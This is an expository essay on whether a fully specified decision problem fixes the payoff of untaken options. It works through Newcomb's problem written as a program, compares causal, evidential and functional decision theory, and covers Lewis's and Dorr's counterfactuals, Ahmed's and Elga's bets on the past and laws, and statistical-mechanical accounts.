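# Whether a decision problem fixes what would follow from a different choice

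## Newcomb's problem written as a program

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing between options. The best-known theories rank the options by what would happen if the agent took each one, and recommend the highest-ranked one. The agent takes only one option, so every such ranking includes at least one payoff that the agent never receives. A counterfactual payoff is what the agent would receive if it took an option that it may not take.

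It is usually easy to say what would have followed from a different choice. A person who left an umbrella at home and got wet has a fair idea of how the walk would have gone with it. The question is harder when the scenario is deterministic, so that the agent's make-up settles its choice in advance, and something else in the scenario depends on that same make-up. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a deterministic decision procedure running inside a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, so at first glance the question of what "would happen" if it selected another seems ill-defined. Decision theorists disagree over whether a complete description of such a scenario, down to the last particle or line of code, fixes the answer. If it does not, the answer has to come from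 whoever states the problem or from the decision theory someone applies to it.

### The boxes and the four amounts

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents.

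The argument for taking one box is that agents who do so nearly always find the million in it, while agents who take both nearly always find it empty. The argument for taking both is that the money is already there or not, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the one. Neal (2026) writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

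Both sides accept the same four amounts:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table gives a payoff for each pair of a prediction and a choice, but not for each choice alone. To assign a payoff to each choice, somebody has to decide which prediction column the agent would be in if it chose differently, and the two sides disagree about that.

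### Running the program

A program makes the disagreement easier to see because it leaves no background detail to argue over. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code in which the agent's algorithm appears twice. In the version below, that algorithm is called A, and it returns 1 to take only the opaque box or 2 to take both.

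```
def world():
    prediction = A()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    visible = 1000 if choice == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

This is a world program, a deterministic program that contains the agent's algorithm, A, and returns the agent's payoff. The predictor forecasts the choice by running A. Since A is deterministic and receives no input, it gives the same result on both calls, so the prediction is always right.

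Suppose A takes both boxes. The first call returns 2, so the opaque box gets nothing. The second call also returns 2, so the agent collects the visible $1,000, and the program returns 1,000.

A reader can try to work out from the code what taking one box would have paid by changing A's result from 2 to 1 and running the program again, but the answer depends on which calls are changed. If only the second call changes, the opaque box is still empty and the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, so the program returns 0. If both calls change, the predictor expects one box and fills it, the agent takes it, and the program returns 1,000,000.

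The same thing happens with an agent that takes one box, whose actual payoff is $1,000,000. Changing only the second call leaves the million in place and adds the visible $1,000, for a total of $1,001,000. Changing both calls empties the opaque box and leaves $1,000.

| Agent | Actual payoff | Other option, second call changed | Other option, both calls changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
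| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each row, the code and the run are the same for both answers, so a printout of every intermediate value would also be the same. Yet the ranking of the options depends on how the change is made. For either agent, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead if only the second call changes, while one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead if both calls change.

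A occurs twice in the program, so changing it in both places changes both the choice and the prediction. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov 2010) gives reason to doubt that this settles what would follow from a different choice. The world program takes no input, so anyone can replace each call with the text of A, leaving a fixed computation in which no element stands out as the thing the agent controls. Nesov then varies the program so that the predictor runs a different algorithm, one that always gives the same output as A but may look nothing like it. A now occurs only once, so changing it changes the choice but not the prediction. The predictor is still accurate, and the boxes and the money are the same. The rule "change every occurrence of A" therefore gives $0 or $1,000,000 for the same untaken option, depending on how the programmer wrote the predictor.

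In another variant, Nesov makes the choice an explicit input, `world(action)`, and leaves the prediction inside the program. This program has a value for each option. For the two-boxer, input 2 gives 1,000 and input 1 gives 0. But those values depend on the programmer's decision to connect the input to the choice and not to the prediction. If the input were connected to both, input 1 would give 1,000,000. Nesov advises leaving this dependence out of the problem statement and having the agent reconstruct it from the definitions of the agent and the world. This assumes that the definitions contain enough information to do so.

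### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Three decision theories fill in the missing payoff in three ways.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause, holding fixed everything they do not causally influence. The prediction came before the choice, so CDT holds it fixed, which means changing only the second call. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks options by their expected payoff given that the agent takes them. Functional decision theory (FDT) ranks them by what would follow if the agent's decision function had a different output wherever anything computes or accurately predicts that function, so both calls change.

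*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that introduced FDT, works through all three with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. The program can model such a predictor with an added variable that is true in 99 runs out of 100. When the variable is false, the predictor acts on the opposite of A's result. Once the variable is set, the rest of the program runs deterministically, as before.

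EDT weighs each payoff by its probability given the option:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990 = $11,000

EDT therefore recommends one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for EDT's one-box figure, evidently a slip, since they give the same product as $990,000 for FDT.) EDT would recommend one box even if the predictor were only slightly better than chance. Neal writes R for the predictor's accuracy and notes that EDT favours one box whenever 1,000,000R is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

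A conditional probability is a proportion within a group. If the box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing, then it is full in 99 of every 100 cases in which the agent takes one box. This proportion does not establish what would happen if an agent who takes both boxes took only one instead. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. The standard formula for conditional probability also gives no value when the condition has probability zero, as one-boxing does for an agent already certain that it will take both boxes.

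The 99% figure assumes that nothing the agent knows about itself changes the predictor's accuracy, given the choice. Neal states this condition, but discussions often leave it out. In Neal's example of a failure, a game-show contestant knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. An agent that had read its own source code and seen what A returns would be in the same position, with even stronger evidence about what the box contains.

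CDT needs a probability that the box is full, whatever the agent does. Call it p:

- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it without anyone having to know p.

Interventions are the usual way to define "what the option would cause" exactly. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes a scenario as a list of equations, one giving each variable in terms of its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation, substituting a chosen value for it in the other equations, and recomputing everything downstream. In a graph with arrows from causes to effects, this removes the arrows into the variable and keeps the arrows out of it. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, the choice does not appear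 in the equation for the prediction, so setting the choice to one box does not change the prediction.

FDT also uses an intervention, but on the output of the function that the agent and the predictor share. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly they show the same number, because they compute the same sum. If the shared function's output is "one box", the agent takes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "both boxes", the probability is 0.01 and the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but it relies on a correlation of any kind, while FDT relies only on the predictor tracking the agent's function.

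This creates a problem, because if A in fact returns 2, then "A returns 1" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159" and is true in no possible world. A conditional with a logically impossible if-clause is called a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem sensible, since mathematicians reason about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, no counterpossible is formally more valid than another. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They also make a similar complaint against CDT, arguing that imagining the choice changing while the agent's function stays the same is like imagining a sound calculator showing 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. In the two-call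 program, the complaint seems to apply to both theories, because a run in which A returns 2 on the first call and 1 on the second is just as impossible as a run in which a two-boxing A returns 1 twice.

 In plainer terms, the complaint holds for this program, and it counts against both ways of changing the calls.

The three theories agree about the value of the option that the agent is almost certain to take, and disagree only about the other option. Suppose that the agent is almost certain to take both boxes, so that p is very nearly 0.01. Two-boxing is then worth about $11,000 on all three theories, but one-boxing is worth about $10,000 on CDT and $990,000 on EDT and FDT. If the agent is instead almost certain to take one box, one-boxing is worth about $990,000 on all three, but two-boxing is worth about $991,000 on CDT and $11,000 on EDT and FDT.

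The method of intervention does not settle which calls should change either. Sjölander's model also has a variable for the agent's decision theory, which influences the prediction, so intervening on it can change the prediction along with the choice. Sjölander uses this intervention to answer a policy-maker's question about which decision theory to promote in a population, and finds that CDT beats EDT only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small sum to the large one. With Newcomb's amounts that ratio is 0.001, so EDT does better if the switch raises the probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

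CDT's usual answer also assumes that the agent knows which call it is. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, and that on a functionalist view of consciousness (roughly, that the right computation is enough for a mind) the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation. The first call, which is the simulation, causes the opaque box to be full or empty. Neal concludes that CDT also recommends taking only the opaque box in that scenario.

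### What it could mean for a scenario to fix the payoffs

The claim that the scenario fixes the payoffs has at least three readings, and people who seem to disagree about it sometimes have different ones in mind.

On the strongest reading, the description entails the payoffs, so it would be a contradiction to accept the code but deny that one-boxing would have paid a certain amount. The "if" of elementary logic cannot express this, because it makes a conditional true whenever the if-clause is false. For a two-boxer, "if A returns 1, the program returns 1,000,000" is true, but so is the same sentence with 0 or 5 in place of 1,000,000. (Slepnev's agent chooses by searching for proofs of such conditionals, so it needs special care.) A defender of the strong reading therefore needs a stricter "if", and has to show that the description alone makes conditionals that use it true or false.

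A weaker reading lets us supplement the description with a general rule for counterfactuals, one that applies to every scenario and has no special clause for Newcomb's problem. Under a common rule, a counterfactual is true if its then-clause holds in the closest possible world where its if-clause holds. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) writes this as a function that takes the actual world and an option and returns another world. A one-boxer who says that the opaque box would have been empty had she taken both is using a function that changes the prediction along with her choice, whereas a two-boxer who says that it would have been empty even had he taken only one is using a function that keeps the prediction fixed. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) similarly describes a disagreement between theories. The choice and the prediction are definite in every world, and CDT differs from a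 rival theory over whether the past has to be independent of the decision.

Adding either rule to the program gives a definite payoff, but the two payoffs differ. Whether the scenario itself fixes the payoff depends on where the rule comes from. A full account of the facts might include the rule if it belongs to the meaning of "would" or to the laws of physics, but if each decision theory supplies its own rule, the facts alone do not fix the payoff. Applying the rule also requires identifying the option in the description. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate model would show the agent as a mass of transistors or neurons, and that it is not obvious how to draw a causal graph in which its action is a single node.

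On the weakest reading, the description fixes the payoffs only if it already includes them, as `world(action)` or a table with one entry per option does. This is true but doesn't help with the original program, which has no such entry.

A more familiar complaint is that Newcomb's problem leaves out details. Neal discusses a 2011 argument by David Wolpert and Gregory Benford that the problem is incomplete, because on one interpretation the prediction depends probabilistically on the choice and on another it does not. Neal replies that the second interpretation discards the predictor's skill, and that a prediction can be correlated with a choice without the choice causing it. The reply seems right, but the two-call program raises the difficulty again, even though all of its code is given and the predictor is still skilled.

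There are four views about where the counterfactual payoff comes from. The first is that the physical facts fix it, because they make some claims about what would follow from each option true and others false. Allan Gibbard and William Harper's formula for expected utility uses the probabilities of such claims. The second is that the decision theory supplies it by constructing a hypothetical for each option, an imagined scenario that is used to compare options and need not describe any real possibility. The third is that the payoff must be given as part of the problem, so a scenario with no payoff for the untaken option is an incomplete decision problem. The fourth, held by some evidential decision theorists, is that conditional probabilities are enough, since an agent can rank its options by what each would be evidence for, without any fact about what would have happened otherwise.

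## The view that physical facts fix the payoffs

Causal decision theorists usually treat the payoff of an untaken option as an ordinary matter of fact. By the time the agent chooses in Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box or left it empty. Either way, the second box adds $1,000, so the agent should take both.

Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one option does better than the other in every state the world might be in. The argument works only if the choice has no influence on which state the world is in. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that either way she would rather not have spent the week studying. She has ignored the effect of studying on the result. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) includes this restriction in the argument. An agent should choose one option over another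 if she is certain that she has no influence over whether some proposition is true, and she prefers that option both if the proposition is true and if it is false. In Newcomb's problem, the proposition is that the opaque box contains the million.

Suppose that a friend of the agent can see into the opaque box from behind. Whether or not the friend sees money there, she will hope that the agent takes both boxes. The agent knows this without asking. An agent who takes one box also knows which alternative would have left her better off, and by how much. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, takes the argument to rest on the rule that nobody should choose an act she knows would make her worse off than some alternative she can identify. Causal theorists grant that one-boxers tend to leave with more money, but attribute this to what the predictor left in the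 box.

### Two formulas for what an option would bring

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. The answers have the form "if I did A, O would result", which philosophers write as A □→ O. The expected utility of A is then:

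U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) is the value the agent gives to O, and P is her degree of belief. Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability P(O | A) instead of P(A □→ O).

An agent who is 30% confident that the opaque box is full should also be 30% confident that she would get $1,000,000 if she took it alone, and 30% confident that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both. By the formula, one-boxing is then worth $300,000 and two-boxing is worth $301,000.

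This result depends on how we read "if". Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, imagines two people talking on a high roof with no safety net below. The first tells the second that she would die if she jumped. The second replies that she has no wish to die, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first speaker holds fixed the absence of a net and the second holds fixed her own wish to live. The second speaker's claim is a backtracking counterfactual, since it implies that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently now.

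Gibbard and Harper's formula requires the other reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* expresses doubt that English conditionals about the past always work that way, but grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they want. The contents of the box then make each conditional true or false, but they don't determine the reading, which Gibbard and Harper chose.

Lewis published another version of causal decision theory in 1981. His starting point is the dependency hypothesis, a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present actions. She does not know which dependency hypothesis is true, so she divides her confidence among them:

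U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A & K)

Here K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) gives two for Newcomb's problem. On one, taking only the opaque box would bring $0 and taking both boxes would bring $1,000. On the other, the amounts are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Each hypothesis therefore includes a payoff for the option the agent does not take.

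The two formulas agree about Newcomb's problem, but they can disagree when chance is involved. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, describes a bet that costs $100 and pays back $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose that nothing settles how the coin would have landed if the agent had bet. Then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true, the agent gives each a probability of zero, and Gibbard and Harper's formula values the bet at zero, even though it is sure to lose money. Lewis's dependency hypotheses can include the chance of each outcome, which gives the bet its correct value of −$99.50. Lewis thought that causal theorists differ mainly in emphasis and formulation, but Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too ecumenical.

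On both formulas, the agent is uncertain about the world. There is a fact about what each option would lead to, or at least about the chances of each outcome, and the theory combines her beliefs about that fact with her values. For a two-boxer in the two-call program, a causal theorist holds that one-boxing would yield $0 under the true dependency hypothesis, because only the second call would change. On this view, that is true whatever decision theory the agent uses, even if she doesn't know it.

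### Choosing otherwise in a deterministic world

If the laws of nature are deterministic, a complete state of the world at one time and the laws together settle everything the agent does. Suppose that she takes both boxes. Any possible world in which she takes only one must have a different past or break one of our laws. Gallow sets out the difficulty as a conflict between four claims, each of which seems true:

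- If she had chosen differently, nothing would have broken a law of nature.
- If she had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
- If she had chosen differently, something would have been different.
- If two things would have been true, whatever follows from them together would also have been true.

The initial conditions and the laws entail everything that actually happens. So if both would still have held if the agent had chosen differently, and whatever follows from them would have held too, nothing would have been different. This contradicts the claim that something would have been different, so at least one of these claims must be rejected. Few people want to reject the claim that something would have been different, because then every option would have the same utility and no choice could be irrational.

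Lewis allows the laws to be broken. *Causal Decision Theory is false* explains Lewis's account with the example of Nixon and the button on his washing machine. Suppose that Nixon does not press it. In the closest worlds where he does, everything matches ours until shortly before then. Then a neuron fires that did not fire in our world, Nixon presses the button, and everything afterwards follows our laws. Lewis calls an event like the neuron's firing a small miracle because it breaks a law of our world. In Newcomb's problem, the miracle would come after the predictor had finished, so it would not change the contents of the box.

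Cian Dorr (2016) argues that if the agent had chosen differently, the laws of nature would have been the same but the past would have been slightly different, all the way back to the universe's initial conditions. The difference can be microscopic, so that history looks like ours until shortly before the choice. If the predictor's forecast does not depend on such fine detail, the box would contain the same amount of money on this account too.

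Gallow finds both accounts hard to believe. If Lewis is right, a reader who had decided to skip Gallow's paper would have falsified our best theories of fundamental physics. If Dorr is right, the same decision would have required a different beginning to the universe, although nobody can causally influence how the universe began. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden accepts that under determinism either the laws or the past depends counterfactually but not causally on what we do. Hedden concludes that decision theory should follow the counterfactuals rather than causation. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory were already using counterfactuals but disagreed about how to interpret them.

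### Ahmed's bet on the past

Lewis and Dorr can agree about an ordinary Newcomb problem. Arif Ahmed devised a case in which they recommend different options.

Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie two bets on the same proposition, P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is roughly the proposition that the past causes her to take Bet 2. Ahmed defines it more exactly as the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

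| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is convinced that determinism is true, and also that she is free to take either bet. She cannot influence what happened ten million years ago, so CDT holds P fixed. If her probability for P is p, then:

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1 is ahead of Bet 2 by $9 for every value of p, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past and the laws did not determine that she would take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. So Bet 2 is ahead by $2 when the laws are held fixed. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could win a dollar from a hand-raiser every time, and that everyone involved could know this in advance.

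The $9 advantage comes from Lewis's miracles. If Suzie takes Bet 2 and wins $1, then on Lewis's account P would still have been true if she had taken Bet 1. A small miracle would have raised her hand, and she would have won $10. If she takes Bet 1 and loses $1, P would still have been false if she had taken Bet 2, and she would have lost $10. So Bet 1 does better in both comparisons, but each comparison involves a world where one of our laws fails. In Ahmed's redrawn table, Bet 1 pays −$1 if the laws hold and +$10 if they fail, while Bet 2 pays +$1 if they hold and −$10 if they fail. In effect, Bet 1 is a ten-to-one bet that a law of nature is about to fail, which Suzie is certain will not happen.

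On Dorr's account, the past would have been different if Suzie had chosen differently, so CDT recommends Bet 2. The laws, the actual past and what Suzie does are the same on both accounts. But if she takes Bet 2, Bet 1 would have won her $10 on Lewis's account and lost her $1 on Dorr's.

The problem would remain without determinism. Ahmed also describes a case with chancy laws, in which a proposition about the distant past has a 20% chance of being true if the agent takes one option and an 80% chance if she takes the other. The first option pays $3 if the proposition is true and costs $1 if it is false. The second pays $1 if it is true and costs $3 if it is false. CDT recommends the first option because it is $2 better in each case. But given these probabilities, the first option loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents.

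A causal theorist could try to make CDT recommend Bet 2 by changing the theory of causation. On the agency theory, roughly, one thing causes another if the two would stay correlated when an agent freely manipulated the first. Suzie's choice then causally influences the distant past, and CDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed replies that, on this theory, every human action would influence all of its own determining causes. He finds this so far from ordinary causation that he doubts the theory is about causation at all, though he leaves readers free to accept that consequence.

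Ahmed reports that everyone he asked about the bet, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. Thoughtful people disagree about Newcomb's problem, so he says the charge that CDT gives bad advice has wider appeal in Suzie's case, though perhaps it is no more justified. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks the wording produces much of this agreement. If P is the proposition that the past is causing Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her control and CDT also recommends Bet 2. Phrases such as "the actual laws" cause a similar problem, because they can refer either to whatever laws turn out to hold or to one particular set of laws. If Billy settles the bets by watching her hand, the payoffs depend on her hand and not on the distant past.

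To avoid these problems, Schwarz would spell out P as a list of possible arrangements of matter in the distant past. The case then seems to him like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state as the prediction, and he leans towards raising the hand, though without much confidence. This weakens the argument from popular opinion, since people who picture Billy watching Suzie's hand are judging an easier case, but it does not settle whether Suzie would have won $10.

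### Elga's conflict between two principles

Schwarz thinks a bet on the laws themselves is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory, D. She can affirm D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down, and she wants only to affirm truths and deny falsehoods. She should surely raise her hand. Yet on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, she should keep it down. If D is true and she affirms it, then if she had denied it, a miracle would have made D false and her denial true. If D is true and she denies it, then if she had affirmed it, a miracle would have made D false and her affirmation false. The options therefore tie whenever D is true. If D is false, denying it does better, so she should deny D if she has the slightest doubt about it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, conclude that CDT as it stands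 implies that people should deny Newtonian physics however confident they are of it. They blame the standard method of assessing counterfactuals, not CDT itself.

Elga pairs this bet with a second case he calls "Newcomb on the past", in which the agent has the same beliefs and options. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she now raises her hand. She very much wants H to be true, but she slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H corresponds to the million dollars, and keeping her hand down corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. She cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so the argument for two-boxing also supports keeping her hand down.

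Causal theorists are under pressure to accept that the agent should affirm the well-supported laws in the first case and keep the hand down in the second. Elga proves that no suppositional decision theory can give both verdicts. Such a theory takes each option in turn, supposes that the agent chooses it, and averages the value of the possibilities that remain. Gibbard and Harper's theory, Lewis's theory and evidential decision theory are all suppositional.

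The proof needs only a few comparisons of probabilities:

1. Suppose that she raises her hand. If D is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose that she keeps it down. If H is true, D must be false, so the falsity of D is at least as probable as H.
3. To recommend affirming D in the first case, the theory must make D more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than the falsity of D is on the supposition that she keeps it down.
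4. It follows that H is more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she does not.

If she cares enough about H, the theory must then recommend raising her hand in the second case, just as EDT recommends one-boxing. A causal theorist who wants to affirm the laws must therefore treat H, a claim about 1900, as less probable supposing she keeps her hand down.

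Elga lists several ways out and does not choose between them. A causal theorist could refuse to affirm D, arguing that laws only summarise what happens and so depend partly on what people do. She could raise her hand in the second case, as evidential theorists would. Or she could look for a non-suppositional theory, such as Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which gives both verdicts but faces its own counterexamples.

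EDT avoids Elga's conflict by rejecting the argument for two-boxing, but Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, describes a bet that is also a problem for EDT. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory and, separately, for a claim about the early universe. Together, the theory and the claim entail that she will lower her arm. Lowering it signals that she accepts both, and raising it signals that she denies that both are true. She wants to signal truly, so given her evidence she should lower it. But if she raises it, at least one of the two is false, so her signal is certainly true, whereas if she lowers it, her signal is only very probably true. EDT therefore favors raising it. Schwarz suggests that perhaps we should not evaluate options by considering possible situations in which the agent chooses them.

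### Replies that keep the past, the laws or both

Gallow denies that if two things would each have been true, whatever follows from them together would also have been true. He evaluates counterfactuals with a causal model, a list of equations like Sjölander's. In his model of a bet on a miracle, one variable stands for the agent's choice, another for whether a miracle occurs, and a third for her winnings. The choice does not influence whether a miracle occurs, so when the choice is changed, there is still no miracle. In a separate model, changing the choice likewise leaves the initial conditions as they were.

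Gallow tests this with two bets. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. The agent is certain that there are no miracles, so she should take a. On Lewis's account, someone who takes a gets $10 but would have got $11 from b, while someone who takes b gets $1 but would have got nothing from a. CDT therefore recommends b. If the bets are on the initial conditions instead, CDT wrongly recommends b on Dorr's account too. On Gallow's models, CDT recommends a in both cases.

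There is no possible world in which the agent chooses differently, the laws hold and the past is unchanged. Gallow says that if she had chosen differently, the laws would still have held, and that if she had chosen differently, the past would still have been the same, but he rejects the inference that combines these claims. Elga's proof therefore doesn't apply to his view, because it assumes that the probabilities given an option are spread over possible worlds. In 2014, Schwarz raised a worry about how proposals of this sort can value an outcome that is incomplete or contradictory. Gallow also grants that writing down a causal model does not make it correct, since he could as easily write one in which Donald Trump's election depended on whether Gallow cut his toenails. His counterfactuals therefore describe facts about the world only if there is a fact about which causal model is correct,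 and he offers a theory of causal influence to supply that fact.

Sandgren and Williamson allow that Suzie would have won $10 with Bet 1, but deny that this gives her a reason to take it. On their Selective Causal Decision Theory, an agent first sets aside any combination of an option and a dependency hypothesis that she is certain would break a law. For each option, she then adjusts her probabilities to exclude the hypotheses set aside for that option, and calculates expected utility as usual. With Ahmed's payoffs, only the $1 loss remains for Bet 1 and only the $1 gain for Bet 2, so Suzie takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent is not certain that any combination would break a law, so she sets nothing aside and takes both boxes.

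The theory is less definite when the agent is only 99% confident that the past determines her choice. If she may set aside only what she is certain would break a law, she should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, someone has to choose a threshold. Sandgren and Williamson remain broadly neutral. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that their theory secures two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Kment makes a related proposal in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), where whether the agent should follow EDT or CDT depends partly on her beliefs about whether facts outside her influence determine her action. On both proposals, even an agent who knows what would have happened can't rank the options without a rule from the decision theory for when that information should count.

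Some causal theorists reply that Suzie does not face a decision at all. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, raises a related difficulty, since comparing two options in exactly the same circumstances gives no result if one of the combinations is impossible. Sandgren and Williamson attribute the "no decision" reply to Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, and answer it with a case in which the agent has three options and the facts rule out exactly one. Option A1 pays $100 if the facts rule out A1 and nothing otherwise. Options A2 and A3 each pay nothing if the facts rule out that same option, and $10 otherwise:

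| | Facts rule out A1 | Facts rule out A2 | Facts rule out A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| A2 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| A3 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two options remain open in every column, so the agent has a choice. She can never lawfully collect the $100, so she should take A2 or A3. A theory that counts every cell would favour A1 if she were confident enough that the facts ruled out A1, and a theory that does not treat this as a decision would give her no advice.

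In recent replies, philosophers look for the fault in how theorists suppose that an agent chooses an option. McNamara defends a contextualist version of CDT in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. Elga had considered a similar idea. On that idea, an agent betting on the laws would hold the laws fixed but not the distant past, while an agent in "Newcomb on the past" would hold the distant past fixed but not the laws. He noted that it is hard to say in general which to hold fixed, particularly when a decision combines both kinds of bet. Fusco replies to Elga by treating laws as predictors and rejecting a key assumption of his proof. Schwarz is now tempted to say that there is no fact about what the agent should do in either bet, because supposing the propositions involved has no defined meaning. If that is correct, the physical facts do not fix the payoffs in these cases, though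 they may still do so in ordinary ones.

### Counterfactuals from statistical mechanics

David Albert and Barry Loewer make the strongest claim that physics determines what would follow from a different choice. Their accounts of counterfactuals draw on statistical mechanics, which relates the large-scale behaviour of matter to the motion of its particles. Elga cites their work, along with Douglas Kutach's, as a reason to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary.

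The approach combines the dynamical laws, the hypothesis that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, and a probability distribution over the microscopic states compatible with that beginning. Together they give the probability of one physical event given another. In Loewer's version, we find out what would follow from a decision by calculating probabilities given the decision and the present macroscopic state of the world. The macroscopic state includes where the furniture is and how warm the room is, but not the position of every particle.

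This view explains why decisions seem to affect the future and not the past. The present contains records of earlier events, such as footprints, photographs and memories. Given that the universe began with low entropy, these records make the large-scale past nearly certain, whichever decision we suppose someone makes. They constrain the future much less, so a small difference in someone's brain can make a large difference later.

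In Newcomb's problem, the banknotes are part of the present macroscopic state. If they are in the opaque box, they are there whether we add the decision to take one box or the decision to take both. The calculation therefore gives the causal theorist's answer, that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. It requires no miracles, and it uses a probability distribution that physicists have independent reasons to accept instead of judgements about which world is closest.

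The exact microscopic past still varies with the decision. A theory based on these counterfactuals would recommend taking Bet 2 in Ahmed's case and raising the hand in Elga's "Newcomb on the past". Elga suggests that its defenders could tolerate the second verdict because the agent has eccentric values. Hardly anyone cares about the precise state of the world in 1900. Against Dorr's similar theory, Schwarz objects that an agent who lowers her hand does not bring about the desirable ancient state. He asks why we should think her act is any good, since nothing good results from it.

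The result also depends on where the calculation starts. Suppose we start from the macroscopic state on the day before the prediction, keep the same laws and probability distribution, and add that the agent will take one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time given either choice, the opaque box is now full with probability 0.99. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as in EDT. Physics supports both calculations. The causal theorist prefers the later starting point because the agent can no longer influence the money by then. Albert and Loewer's approach may explain why she can't, but the rule that she should hold fixed whatever she cannot influence is still a claim about how to choose.

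### What a state and the laws leave open

Together, the actual state of the world and the laws entail everything that happens. The laws also entail what would follow from any other complete state. But "she takes one box" describes only a small part of a state, so many complete states fit it.

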